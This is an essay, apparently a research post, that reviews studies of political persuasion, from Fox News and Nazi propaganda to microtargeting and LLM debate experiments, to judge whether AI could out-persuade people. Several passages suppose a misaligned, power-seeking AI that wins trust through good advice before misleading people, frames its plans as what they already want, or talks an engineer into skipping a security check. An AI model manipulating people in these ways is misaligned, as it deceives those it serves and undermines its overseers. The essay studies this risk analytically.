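In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had Fox News by 2000, and estimated that the channel gained Republicans half a point in that year's election. Cable companies may have favoured towns that were already becoming more Republican, but DellaVigna and Kaplan found no sign of this after adjusting for the towns' other characteristics.

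*Bias in Cable News* (2017), by Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu, relied on a different accident, the channel number Fox News had in each area. People who flick through channels tend to watch low-numbered ones more, and Fox News's number was unrelated to the characteristics of residents that predict voting. Where a lower number led people to watch an extra two and a half minutes a week, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. Using a model of how viewers choose channels and how watching changes their views, Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that without Fox News on cable, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008.

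Six points is far above anything field experiments have found for campaign contact in a general election. It is also the least certain number here, because the channel's position mostly affects people who watch a little more or less by chance, and the estimate depends on an assumption about how far their responses apply to devoted viewers. The estimate for 2000 is more convincing, because DellaVigna and Kaplan reached nearly the same figure by another method.

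Broockman and Kalla ran an experiment with roughly 800 people who watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week and almost no CNN, a rival channel with a different political slant. In September 2020, they paid more than 300 of these viewers, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them to make sure they did. Those viewers watched nearly six hours of CNN a week, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2022). Nine in ten participants were Republicans, so they might have been inclined to dismiss what CNN told them.

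The viewers learned from the coverage, and their attitudes became more moderate (Broockman and Kalla, *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, 2025). They became about 7 percentage points more likely to support voting by mail, and 13 points less likely to expect that a victory for Joe Biden would lead to many more shootings of police officers by Black Lives Matter activists. Part of the explanation is what Broockman and Kalla call partisan coverage filtering, which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes as a network's habit of choosing what to report by whether it helps the network's own side. Viewers of one channel can then miss facts that viewers of the other hear every day, even if neither channel broadcasts anything false.

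The experiment probably overstates what a month of casual viewing would do, because people who are paid to watch and tested on the content are more attentive than an ordinary audience. Most of the effects also faded within about two months, after the payments had stopped and viewers had largely gone back to Fox. At an event covered by PolitiFact, Broockman said that partisan media has power "in part because its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

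### Persuasion rates compared

The persuasion rate puts these studies on one scale. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated it for several kinds of news media in their review, and Wang later did the same for Coughlin's radio broadcasts.

| Message | What it moved people to do | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Father Coughlin's broadcasts, 1936 | Vote against Roosevelt | about 28% |
| Free subscription to *The Washington Post*, 2005 | Support the Democrat for governor of Virginia | about 20% |
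| Fox News, 2000 | Vote Republican | 11.6% |
| An independent television channel in Russia, 1999 | Vote for parties opposed to Vladimir Putin | about 8% |
| A newspaper's unexpected endorsement, 2000 | Support Al Gore for president | about 6.5% |
| A newspaper's predictable endorsement, 2000 | Support Al Gore for president | about 2% |

Campaign contact late in an American general election would rank far below all of these. It raises a candidate's support by about 0.13 percentage points among the people it reaches. If half of them already supported the candidate, the persuasion rate is about 0.3%, or about 1% at the top of the confidence interval. By this measure, partisan broadcasting is dozens of times as effective as a leaflet or a phone call, though the comparison is between months of listening and a single contact.

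The ranking within the table is much less reliable. The studies use different methods and measure different behaviour, and each rate depends on who counts as having received the message. DellaVigna and Kaplan's range for Fox News runs from 3% to 28% depending on how they define the audience, which covers nearly all the rates in the table. The endorsements are easier to compare because they come from the same study. Readers gave more weight to an endorsement that went against the newspaper's usual preference, which suggests they allowed for bias.

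We have no comparable rate for the Nazi schools or for RTLM. Every German child had to attend school, so there is no untreated group of the same age, and nobody recorded who listened to RTLM. All the rates in the table therefore come from places where people could choose what to read or hear and where rival sources existed. The objection's first premise, that skilled human persuaders achieve little, is too broad. They leave most of their audience unmoved, but a broadcaster who reaches millions every week can win over a substantial minority.

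### Which advantages require power?

The larger effects depended partly on powers that only a government has. The Nazis could indoctrinate a generation because they could require children to attend their schools and join their youth movement. RTLM's listeners could believe they would go unpunished for killing because the people who controlled the police and army wanted it done. An AI that persuades about as well as the best humans could not copy either method unless it, or people it had already won over, controlled a state.

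Silencing every rival also requires a state, as it did in Germany. Coughlin and Fox News had something weaker, an audience that kept coming back and mostly ignored the alternatives. Building such an audience takes money and a way to reach people, but not public office. A chatbot that people consult every day would have the same advantage, and it could leave out facts just as a television network can. This influence can weaken when people hear from another source, as Fox viewers who watched CNN changed some of their views within a month.

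In this evidence, propaganda repeatedly worked best on people who already agreed with it, and a persuader needs no power to benefit from such agreement. Antisemitic propaganda had the most effect where antisemitism was long established, and Coughlin was most successful among his fellow Catholics. This dependence on prior agreement also limits persuaders, because strengthening a belief is far easier than creating one. The Nazis lost support where they used radio to try to create one. An AI whose aims appealed to nobody would have little prior agreement to draw on, so it would have to present its plans as a way to get something people already wanted.

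Coordinating people can produce large effects while changing their minds even less. Many people will join a risky action only if they expect others to join, and a broadcast can create that expectation if everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. The 2012 version of *Propaganda and Conflict* models this process. Anyone with a large audience could in principle coordinate people this way without holding office. In Rwanda, though, the militias had weapons, local branches and the government's protection before the broadcasts drew in more members.

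Coughlin is the best example of a persuader who had a huge audience but no government power. He reduced Roosevelt's vote, but Roosevelt still carried 46 of the 48 states in 1936. William Lemke, the candidate Coughlin supported, received about 2% of the vote.

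## Why are the effects small, and would the same causes bind an AI?

The objection's second premise is that the causes of these small effects would also hold back an equally skilled AI. That is more plausible for some causes than others.

### Receiving and accepting a message

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. People must first receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then they must accept it. The average effect on a population is therefore

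$$\text{effect} = \text{share reached} \times \text{effect on those reached}$$

Both terms depend on how much attention people pay. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching summary from Masaryk University, Zaller assumed that people more engaged with an issue receive more messages about it. He also assumed that people resist arguments against their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. So the people easiest to win over often don't hear the message, and those who do hear it can usually tell which side it comes from.

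In this invented example, a party sends one message to three equally large groups of voters. The effects are in percentage points of support.

| Attention to politics | Share reached | Effect on those reached | Effect on the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Middle | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| High | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

The average effect is 2.6 points, and the middle group moves most. A persuader skilled enough to double the effect on everyone reached would raise the average to 5.3 points. With these numbers, an AI that was no better than a human in any single exchange could raise it to 10.3 points, four times the current average, by reaching everybody. This assumes that the newly reached people would respond like the others in their group.

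The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the bottleneck in reaching people is attention, because the internet already holds more articles on any topic than anyone will read. He said that hiring someone to write an opinion piece costs a few thousand dollars, but paying to get it in front of people on Facebook costs far more, and perhaps one in a hundred of those who click will finish it. AI reduces the cost of writing, which is the smaller of the two expenses.

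Conversation is different because the main expense is canvassers' time, which wouldn't limit an AI that can talk to a great many people at once. But limited attention would still constrain it, as it does any persuader. The AI needs people who want to talk and an opening to raise the subject. In the eight-week covert experiment, 40% of users never gave the chatbot that opening.

Low reach also can't explain why doorstep canvassing had about zero effect close to American general elections. The experiments compared only people who had answered the door and talked to a canvasser, so these voters received the message but did not accept it.

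### Rival messages

Two campaigns of similar strength can both win votes and leave the result unchanged. Similarly, Mercier expects that if language models make writing more engaging, they will help honest journalists as well as propagandists. People also see far more reliable news than fake news, so he thinks a small improvement in reliable news would outweigh a large one in fake news. He allows that propagandists may save more money, since respectable newspapers won't let a chatbot write their articles.

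This protection depends on who else is speaking and has little to do with whether the persuader is human. AI systems with opposing aims and similar audiences would offset one another much as parties do. In the scenario that worries Altman, everyone talks to the same model, so no rival of equal reach pushes the other way. Even competing models might lean in the same direction if their developers trained them similarly.

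### Knowledge, loyalty and forgetting

Voters who hear a message and don't accept it may be loyal to their party, or they may be weighing the message sensibly against everything else they know. In a thread copied by the site Upcarta, Broockman contrasted "intoxicated partisans" with voters who process information like Bayesians, who adjust a belief in proportion to the strength of new evidence.

Even a perfectly open-minded voter may barely change her view if she already has a lot of information. Suppose she rates a candidate at 50 out of 100 and reads a report that, taken alone, would justify a rating of 80. If her current view rests on two earlier reports of equal weight, her new rating is (2 × 50 + 80) / 3, which is 60. If it rests on 29 earlier reports, her new rating is (29 × 50 + 80) / 30, which is 51.

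Broockman and Kalla found that in 2020, messages about the less familiar candidate moved voters more, as we would expect if persuasion is weaker when voters already know more. They conclude that party loyalty is not the only reason effects are small. Loyalty could still be one reason. The larger effects in primaries and ballot measures don't settle whether it is, because voters in those contests have no party label to follow and also usually know less.

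What people already know limits a persuader who has nothing new to tell them, but an AI may have more to tell them than a human does. According to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, Hackenburg and colleagues traced their AI's advantage to how quickly it produced large amounts of information. Coached human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speeds and message lengths. Knowledge also protects people only on subjects they know about. Most voters have heard a great deal about a presidential candidate by November, but far less about how much authority a ministry should give its software.

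Party loyalty would make people resist an AI that argued against their party, just as it makes them resist a canvasser who does. An AI that could choose what to argue for might avoid this resistance by taking the party's side.

Zaller's model also gives a reason why persuasive effects fade. People answer questions with whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily, so later news crowds out an earlier message. The Fox News viewers fit this account, since most of the effect of watching CNN faded after they went back to their usual channel. Forgetting is a problem for any persuader. A campaign has to pay canvassers to remind people of its message, while a chatbot that people consult every day can easily repeat its own. But repetition doesn't guarantee success, since the covert chatbot had eight weeks and achieved very little.

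### How people check what they hear

Mercier argues more broadly in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are good at protecting themselves from persuasion and are, if anything, too hard to influence. He begins with the evolutionary point that communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average, because animals that mostly lost by listening would evolve to stop. For example, some gazelles jump on the spot when they see wild dogs, which shows that they are fit enough to escape. The dogs can rely on the signal because a sick or injured gazelle couldn't produce it. Humans depend on communication far more than other apes do, and Mercier thinks we can do so safely because we check what we hear.

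He calls these checks open vigilance. We compare a message with what we already believe and look at the arguments for it. We also consider whether the speaker is well informed and has our interests at heart, and whether we could hold them to account for a mistake. When a message clashes with our beliefs and we have no good way to check it, we usually keep our beliefs.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* points out a gap in the evolutionary argument. Our ancestors did not live among competing strangers with mass media, so the failure of modern campaigns is weak evidence of how persuadable humans evolved to be. That criticism is fair, but the campaigns still failed. The absence of mass media from our past is also no reason to feel reassured about AI, since our ancestors had no experience of artificial companions either. Some theorists reject Mercier's view of human nature altogether. *Belief*,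 a psychology paper, describes people as remarkably gullible, though it grants that they can reject information that is implausible or from a dubious source.

The check against prior beliefs would slow an AI as much as a human, but an AI might pass the checks on the source. An assistant that has given someone hundreds of correct answers has a better record than most human advisers and no obvious motive to mislead. Mercier's theory predicts that people will strongly resist a stranger with a sales pitch but resist a familiar adviser much less, which is a problem if the adviser is honest only until it has something to gain.

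Mercier accepts that people change their minds when friends, relatives and colleagues keep raising a subject over a long period. He thinks such conversations help explain why many people in Western countries, not only those in newer generations, have come to support gay marriage over the past 40 years. He isn't worried because he can't see how anyone could do this on a large scale. A chatbot can hold conversations on that scale, although people may not trust it as they trust a friend. Mercier also said in the interview that language models were not his field, and he was speaking before AI had beaten expert persuaders in experiments. Those results weaken his view that AI could not be much more persuasive than the best humans. They don't test his point about attention, because the participants had agreed to talk.

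### The historians' view of Nazi propaganda

Mercier tests his theory on Nazi Germany, since few propagandists have had more power over their audience. He argues that the propaganda barely affected Germans and could not even make them like the Nazis. Historians' findings support part of this view. Welch (2004), in *Nazi Propaganda and the Volksgemeinschaft*, concluded that the regime ultimately failed to replace class and religious loyalties with loyalty to a single national community. Industrial workers remained sceptical of the claim that class divisions had disappeared.

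But Welch thinks converting people is the wrong measure of success. The regime needed most Germans to go along with it, and he argues that propaganda in a closed society, together with economic and welfare policies, secured at least their passive support. Workers who doubted the slogans still cooperated when it suited them. When the economy faltered in 1935, nobody could organize the discontent, because the Nazis controlled the media and had banned every other party. Many young people were enthusiastic. Reports smuggled out by the Social Democrats, who had no reason to flatter the regime, described sons who urged their parents to become good Nazis.

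Hitler's personal image is even harder to reconcile with Mercier's account. The historian Helen Roche, discussing Ian Kershaw's book *The "Hitler Myth"*, describes a lasting gap between Hitler's benevolent reputation and his brutal intentions. Germans cheered many of his foreign policy successes because he seemed to have spared them another war. On this account, people wanted peace but were badly wrong about who would give it to them. Being wary of unwelcome messages does not protect people from a leader who appears to offer what they already want.

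All of this evidence is imprecise. Welch notes that the regime held no opinion surveys and that people who feared the police had good reason to hide their views. Terror can produce the same outward behaviour as persuasion, so historians can't say how much of the passive support came from each. Mercier seems right that propaganda rarely replaced people's basic loyalties, but a persuader who only needs people not to resist doesn't have to change those loyalties.

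### Acting against self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They hold this most firmly when the humans work in teams and have simple software to help them. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed matters, but do not accept this for tasks where chance limits what skill can add. They apply the same reasoning to forecasting political events. They stood by their general outlook in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

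A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that people easily mistake a human limit for a natural one. Scientists predicting protein structures were stuck at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The reply also cites an extrapolation by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI matches the best human forecasters by mid-2027. But Narayanan and Kapoor predict only that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, so AI would have to clearly outperform them, not just match them, to refute the prediction.

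The reply's evidence on persuasion itself is weaker. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually beat humans in online debates, but people risk nothing by agreeing with a debater. It also mentions people who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots, and a man whose AI companion may have encouraged him to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases make it plausible that an AI can contribute to terrible acts, but they can't show how much the AI contributed, how often this happens, or whether a human would have had less influence.

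The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is a better test because it involved real money. Techdirt reports that their AI raised substantially more for charity than well-paid professional canvassers did. Import AI (2026) quotes their conclusion that training humans "does not appear to close that gap". This counts against the idea that trained humans are near the ceiling of persuasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests of this kind, because people often give to charity voluntarily and may be happy with the decision. Their prediction about acts against self-interest is still open.

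It is also unclear what counts as such an act. Mercier admits at the start of his book that he once gave twenty euros to a stranger who posed as a doctor with a lost wallet. He acted against his interest without realizing it, as most fraud victims do. Persuading someone to do what they know will harm them is far harder, and an AI seeking power would seldom need to. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* rejects the comparison with a salesman for a related reason. If an AI's advice is usually excellent, people will benefit from trusting it and may not notice when some of it is wrong. Such an AI would need to give better advice than most humans, but it could do this without being a better talker.

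Institutions can protect people who don't notice they are being deceived. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best defences against fraudulent emails are filters, browser warnings and staff training, and that it matters much less who or what wrote the email. Filters reduce the share of people who receive such emails, and training makes those who do receive them less likely to be fooled. Both work against human and AI persuaders. They are less useful against an AI assistant that the organization has installed and told its staff to rely on.

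### One more message or all of them

Nearly all the small estimates measure the effect of adding one persuader's messages to everything else people hear. Even the eight-month advertising programme that Aggarwal and colleagues studied competed with the news, other campaigns, and voters' families and friends. A persuader who controlled most of what people heard could have a much larger effect, which these experiments can't measure.

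The difference is easy to calculate using Zaller's idea that people answer by averaging the considerations in their heads. Suppose a voter remembers 100 messages in favour of a proposal and 100 against, and her chance of supporting it equals the share in favour. One more favourable message raises that chance from 50% to 101/201, a gain of a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small for an experiment with 10,000 people in each group to detect. If she had instead heard only 50 of the opposing messages, her chance would be 100/150, or 67%. A researcher who measured only the effect of the additional message would conclude that messages hardly matter.

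This model exaggerates, because people also learn from their own lives. Someone who has lost a job, for example, does not need the news to learn that times are hard. Zaller (2012) later wrote, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, that his model was sound but that his book had paid too little attention to opinions that elites cannot easily shape.

Controlling what people hear can also work by preventing their opinions from changing. Mercier thinks Russia's propaganda about the invasion of Ukraine succeeded mainly because the state stopped foreign media from changing Russians' minds. Many already thought poorly of Ukraine and assumed that their government had good reasons for invading. Researchers looking for changed minds would have found few and might have concluded that the propaganda was ineffective.

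## Does tailoring a message to the person make it much stronger?

Most of the campaigns and broadcasters described so far sent one message to many people. A good salesperson adjusts the pitch to the customer, and an AI could do the same for millions of people at almost no cost. If tailoring made messages much stronger, an AI that argued no better than the best humans could still exceed the limits of human campaigns. Researchers call this personalization when the persuader fits a message to what they know about one recipient, and microtargeting when a campaign matches messages to groups.

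### The idea behind Cambridge Analytica

The idea became famous through Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted a method of inferring voters' personalities from what they did online, then writing messages that played on each person's psychological weaknesses (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*).

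Inferring someone's personality from online data is realistic. Simchon and colleagues cite research that used 300 Facebook likes to judge a person's personality more accurately than their spouse could. It is harder to establish whether this knowledge helps to persuade anyone. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) built on laboratory studies in which appeals changed behaviour more when they fitted the recipient's psychology. The technique had been hard to study outside the laboratory because personality tests normally need questionnaires, and social media data offered an alternative. Michal Kosinski, who never worked for Cambridge Analytica, concluded that such targeting is effective as mass persuasion, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Simchon and colleagues think Cambridge Analytica, which closed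 in 2018, most likely exaggerated its own claims.

### Why one message may be enough

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. In this invented example, a campaign has two messages and two groups of voters of equal size. The numbers are the percentage points of support each message gains.

| Group | Message about cost | Message about fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Younger voters | 4 | 3 |
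| Older voters | 3 | 1 |

Sending everyone the message about cost gains 3.5 points on average. Choosing the best message for each group also gains 3.5 points, because the cost message works best for both groups. If the message about fairness moved older voters by 4 points instead of 1, sending either message to everyone would gain 3.5 points, while matching messages to groups would gain 4. Tailoring would then add half a point, or 14%.

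For any number of groups and messages,

$$\text{gain from tailoring} = \sum_g w_g\,(b_g - s_g)$$

Here $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the audience, $b_g$ is the effect on that group of the message that works best for it, and $s_g$ is the effect on that group of the single message that works best for the whole audience. If the two messages are the same, the group adds nothing to the sum.

In Coppock and colleagues' tests, people from different parties responded similarly to the same messages, which suggests that tailoring often adds little. But careful matching would have been valuable for the North Carolina bathroom-law flyers, which seem to have moved Black and white voters in opposite directions.

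A campaign also has to discover which message suits which group. If it tests ten advertisements on 10,000 people, 1,000 people see each one. Four yes-or-no characteristics divide those 1,000 into 16 groups of about 60, far too few to tell apart advertisements whose effects differ by a point or two. An AI that writes a new message for every reader doesn't have to choose from a fixed list, but it still has to guess what will suit that reader, and tailoring adds nothing if the same argument works best for everyone.

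### Messages that fit a profile

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of choosing each person's message from a list. MIT News describes its two phases in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements about a policy (an American immigration bill or universal basic income) or got only basic facts about it. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. In the second phase, they showed more than 5,000 new participants the best advertisement overall, a random one, or one the model chose for them, and again kept a control group.

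Matching the advertisement to a single characteristic, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Matching on more characteristics, such as age and moral values, brought no further benefit. A 70% improvement would raise a gain of 2 points to only 3.4. The advantage varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign.

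Language models can write the messages as well as choose them. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages while participants waited. Some messages drew on up to nine of the reader's real attributes, some drew on false ones, and some were generic. The table gives the effect of each type on average support for a policy position, in points relative to a control group.

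| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to a false profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones and may have been less so, although the difference was not statistically significant. Messages tailored to false profiles were less persuasive than generic ones, so GPT-4 was evidently using the profiles. A study that compares well-matched messages with badly matched ones will therefore make tailoring look more useful than it is, because a persuader can always send a good generic message instead.

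Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument may depend on the issue and not on the reader. GPT-4 may have misjudged what each group believes, or it may have put people off by reducing them to stereotypes. A better model could overcome the last two problems, but if the first explanation is right, a better model would gain little from tailoring.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring. They had a language model try to persuade nearly 3,700 Americans about immigration or the school curriculum. It sent some people a generic paragraph and others one tailored to their demographic profile, and it held conversations with the rest. Almost every version moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points on the attitude scale, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic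 paragraph. However, Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that every version used the same facts and claims. The experiment therefore tested tailored presentation more than tailored arguments.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations because giving an opinion in a survey costs nothing. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read six short posts from cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some addressed everyone, and some matched a very different kind of person. In the first experiment, matched posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, each matched post attracted 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts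 and 11.0% for mismatched ones, a gain of about a quarter of a cent. Because all six posts drew on the same ten cents, this gain is better evidence of which charity people favoured than of whether tailoring made them more generous.

Both experiments used the same AI-written posts but different human writers. In the first, the writers were students and graduates trained in behavioural science. In the second, they were ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. Knowing their readers may have helped them, though the second experiment found no clear difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring added.

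### Messages that fit a personality

Simchon and colleagues tested something closer to Cambridge Analytica's method. They took ten real political advertisements from Facebook and used software to predict whether each would appeal to people high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. British participants then rated how persuasive they found each advertisement, from 1 to 5. For every standard deviation of mismatch between reader and advertisement, the rating fell by 0.07 points in one study and 0.08 in another. When language models rewrote advertisements to suit readers high or low in openness, the effect was smaller, at 0.01 points for GPT-3 (which just missed statistical significance) and 0.03 for ChatGPT.

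Simchon and colleagues estimate that tailoring would persuade an additional 2,490 people out of every 100,000, enough to decide a close election. The estimate is based on people's ratings of how persuasive an advertisement is, and the simulation counts people as persuaded when their rating crosses the middle of the scale. But such ratings are only moderately correlated with people changing their minds. The estimate also compares a perfectly matched advertisement with a typical mismatched one, rather than with the best generic advertisement.

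Other evidence is more favourable to personality matching. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 702 experimental tests that found a correlation of 0.17 between matching a message to its audience and persuasion, which means matching accounted for about 3% of the variation in responses. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that personalized advertisements written by ChatGPT outperformed generic ones among 297 people whose personalities had been measured months earlier. The advertisements were for a weekend in Rome and Nike sneakers. People want different things from a holiday, so tailoring can probably help more there than in an argument about sanctions.

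Telling people that a message is tailored to them may not protect them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), people saw pop-up warnings alongside advertisements matched to their personality, and the matched advertisements were still more persuasive than unmatched ones.

### Tailoring in conversation

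Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They assigned 900 people to ten-minute online debates against another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than when they debated a human who lacked it.

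An 81.2% increase in the odds of agreement means a smaller increase in the number of people who agree. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 30% of people agree with their opponent after debating a human. The odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44% of people, an increase of 14 percentage points. If the share had started at 10%, it would have risen to only 17%.

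Salvi and colleagues give a conversion that doesn't require a starting share. If one person debates the informed GPT-4 and another debates an uninformed human, the first will agree with their opponent more than the second does in 64.4% of cases, ignoring ties (1.812/(1 + 1.812)). If the two opponents were equally persuasive, the figure would be 50%. In a simpler analysis, the average difference was 0.36 points on the five-point agreement scale, equivalent to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

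Even so, this comparison changes both the debater and the information. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile. The original article reported that difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a calculation error, reported in *Author Correction* (September 2026). After the correction, the profile raised the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. By the same conversion, GPT-4 with the profile would win about 60% of untied comparisons against GPT-4 without it, though the true figure could plausibly be between 49% and 69%. Human debaters showed no sign of benefiting from the profile.

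Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, measured the benefit of tailoring far more precisely, in experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. They tried three methods. The first added the person's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it to the model's instructions. The second trained models on past conversations together with these answers and nine demographic and political details. The third used a separate model to predict which of several candidate replies would most persuade that person.

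Together, the three methods added 0.43 points on a 0–100 attitude scale to an effect of 8.5 points without personalization. The confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain is real, but it is only about 5% of the original effect. No method added more than one point in any of the studies. By comparison, instructing a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. The 0.43-point gain doesn't conflict with Salvi and colleagues' result, because their interval includes both a gain that small and a much larger one.

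An AI could also adjust to how someone reacts during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In about half of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the person's heart rate and pupils and was told to infer their state and choose a suitable tone. People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and in 12 of 46 without (26%), which is about twice the share and three times the odds.

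This would be a big effect if it held up, but the study was tiny and each condition covered different topics. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, so its more assertive style may have persuaded people regardless of what the signals showed. It would have been useful to compare this with a chatbot given the same instructions but another person's heart rate, much as Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 false profiles.

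### More data, better models and longer relationships

People who expect tailoring to become much more powerful may be expecting more information about each person, more capable models, or relationships that last longer than a single exchange. Researchers have tested some of these much more than others.

Knowing more about a person seems to help a persuader little, at least for the kinds of facts that fit in a survey. Tappin and colleagues found no gain from using more than one characteristic. Hackenburg and Margetts estimated that each additional attribute added 0.13 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. Even if that estimate is right, going from one attribute to nine would add only about a point. None of these experiments used years of a person's private messages or purchases.

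More capable models are generally more persuasive, but they don't necessarily gain more from knowing about the recipient. The improvement from GPT-3 to ChatGPT in Simchon and colleagues' studies suggests that they might. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found similarly small gains across their studies. The most advanced models in any of these tests date from spring 2025, and models have improved greatly since.

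Tailoring has been tested least in longer relationships. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version kept no memory between sessions, one received summaries of earlier conversations, and one received a summary of a long survey about the person's life. Participants noticed the personalization, but they felt no closer to the personalized chatbots than to the one without memory, and found them no more competent or useful. These ratings rose over the five days in all three groups, so familiarity with the chatbot seems to have mattered more than personalization.

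On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the personalized chatbots, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The version with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so the cause may have been its instructions to personalize. Willingness then rose in every group, and fastest among people whose chatbot had the survey. This is indirect evidence about persuasion because the chatbots were giving advice, not arguing for a position. Five days is also a short time for a relationship to develop. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot had much more time with its users, but it argued for a view they opposed.

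### How much does a profile reveal about someone?

In a published letter, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz cautioned against treating the GPT-4 experiment as proof that AI can't make personalized persuasion stronger. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). Their experiment had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and they expected later research to find some advantage from tailoring.

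A demographic profile is a poor substitute for what a close friend knows, such as what is worrying someone this month, whose opinion they respect and which arguments they have already rejected. A chatbot could learn these things over time. In the five-day study, people revealed more personal details in later sessions, and the increase was steeper when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues provide the best evidence against expecting much from knowledge about a person. They gave their models each person's own explanation of their view, which is more relevant to the argument than age or party, and the gain was still under a point. However, any chatbot learns about a person as they talk and can answer their particular objections. The experiment therefore shows that having information beforehand adds little to what people are about to reveal anyway. It doesn't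 measure how much less persuasive a chatbot would be if it ignored what they said.

Knowing the person may also help unusually little when the subject is policy, since the cost of a new tax is relevant to almost everyone. Tailoring could add much more when the goal is to persuade an engineer to skip a security check, because the best message would differ much more from person to person. One engineer might do it out of sympathy and another out of ambition, and an appeal to the wrong motive could make either of them suspicious. It is plausible that tailoring matters more in such cases, but none of these experiments tests it.

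Knowing about people can also help a persuader choose whom to approach, even if everyone gets the same message. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that studies of average effects can miss a campaign's effect on the groups it targets. For this research, a team led by Young Mie Kim recorded every advertisement that more than 10,000 Americans saw online in the six weeks before the 2016 election. Those who saw Facebook messages discouraging them from voting were 1.9% less likely to vote, according to the alumni magazine On Wisconsin. But the advertisers may have targeted people who were already less likely to vote.

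## Can AI out-persuade the best humans in conversation?

Knowing someone's age or politics adds little to an AI's persuasiveness, so any advantage AI has over people must come from something else. Until recently, studies showed no clear advantage. A pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, summarized in Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), found AI about as persuasive as humans on average. Results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The humans in such comparisons were often ordinary people recruited online, so the results are weak evidence of how AI compares with the best human persuaders.

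### AI against debaters and canvassers

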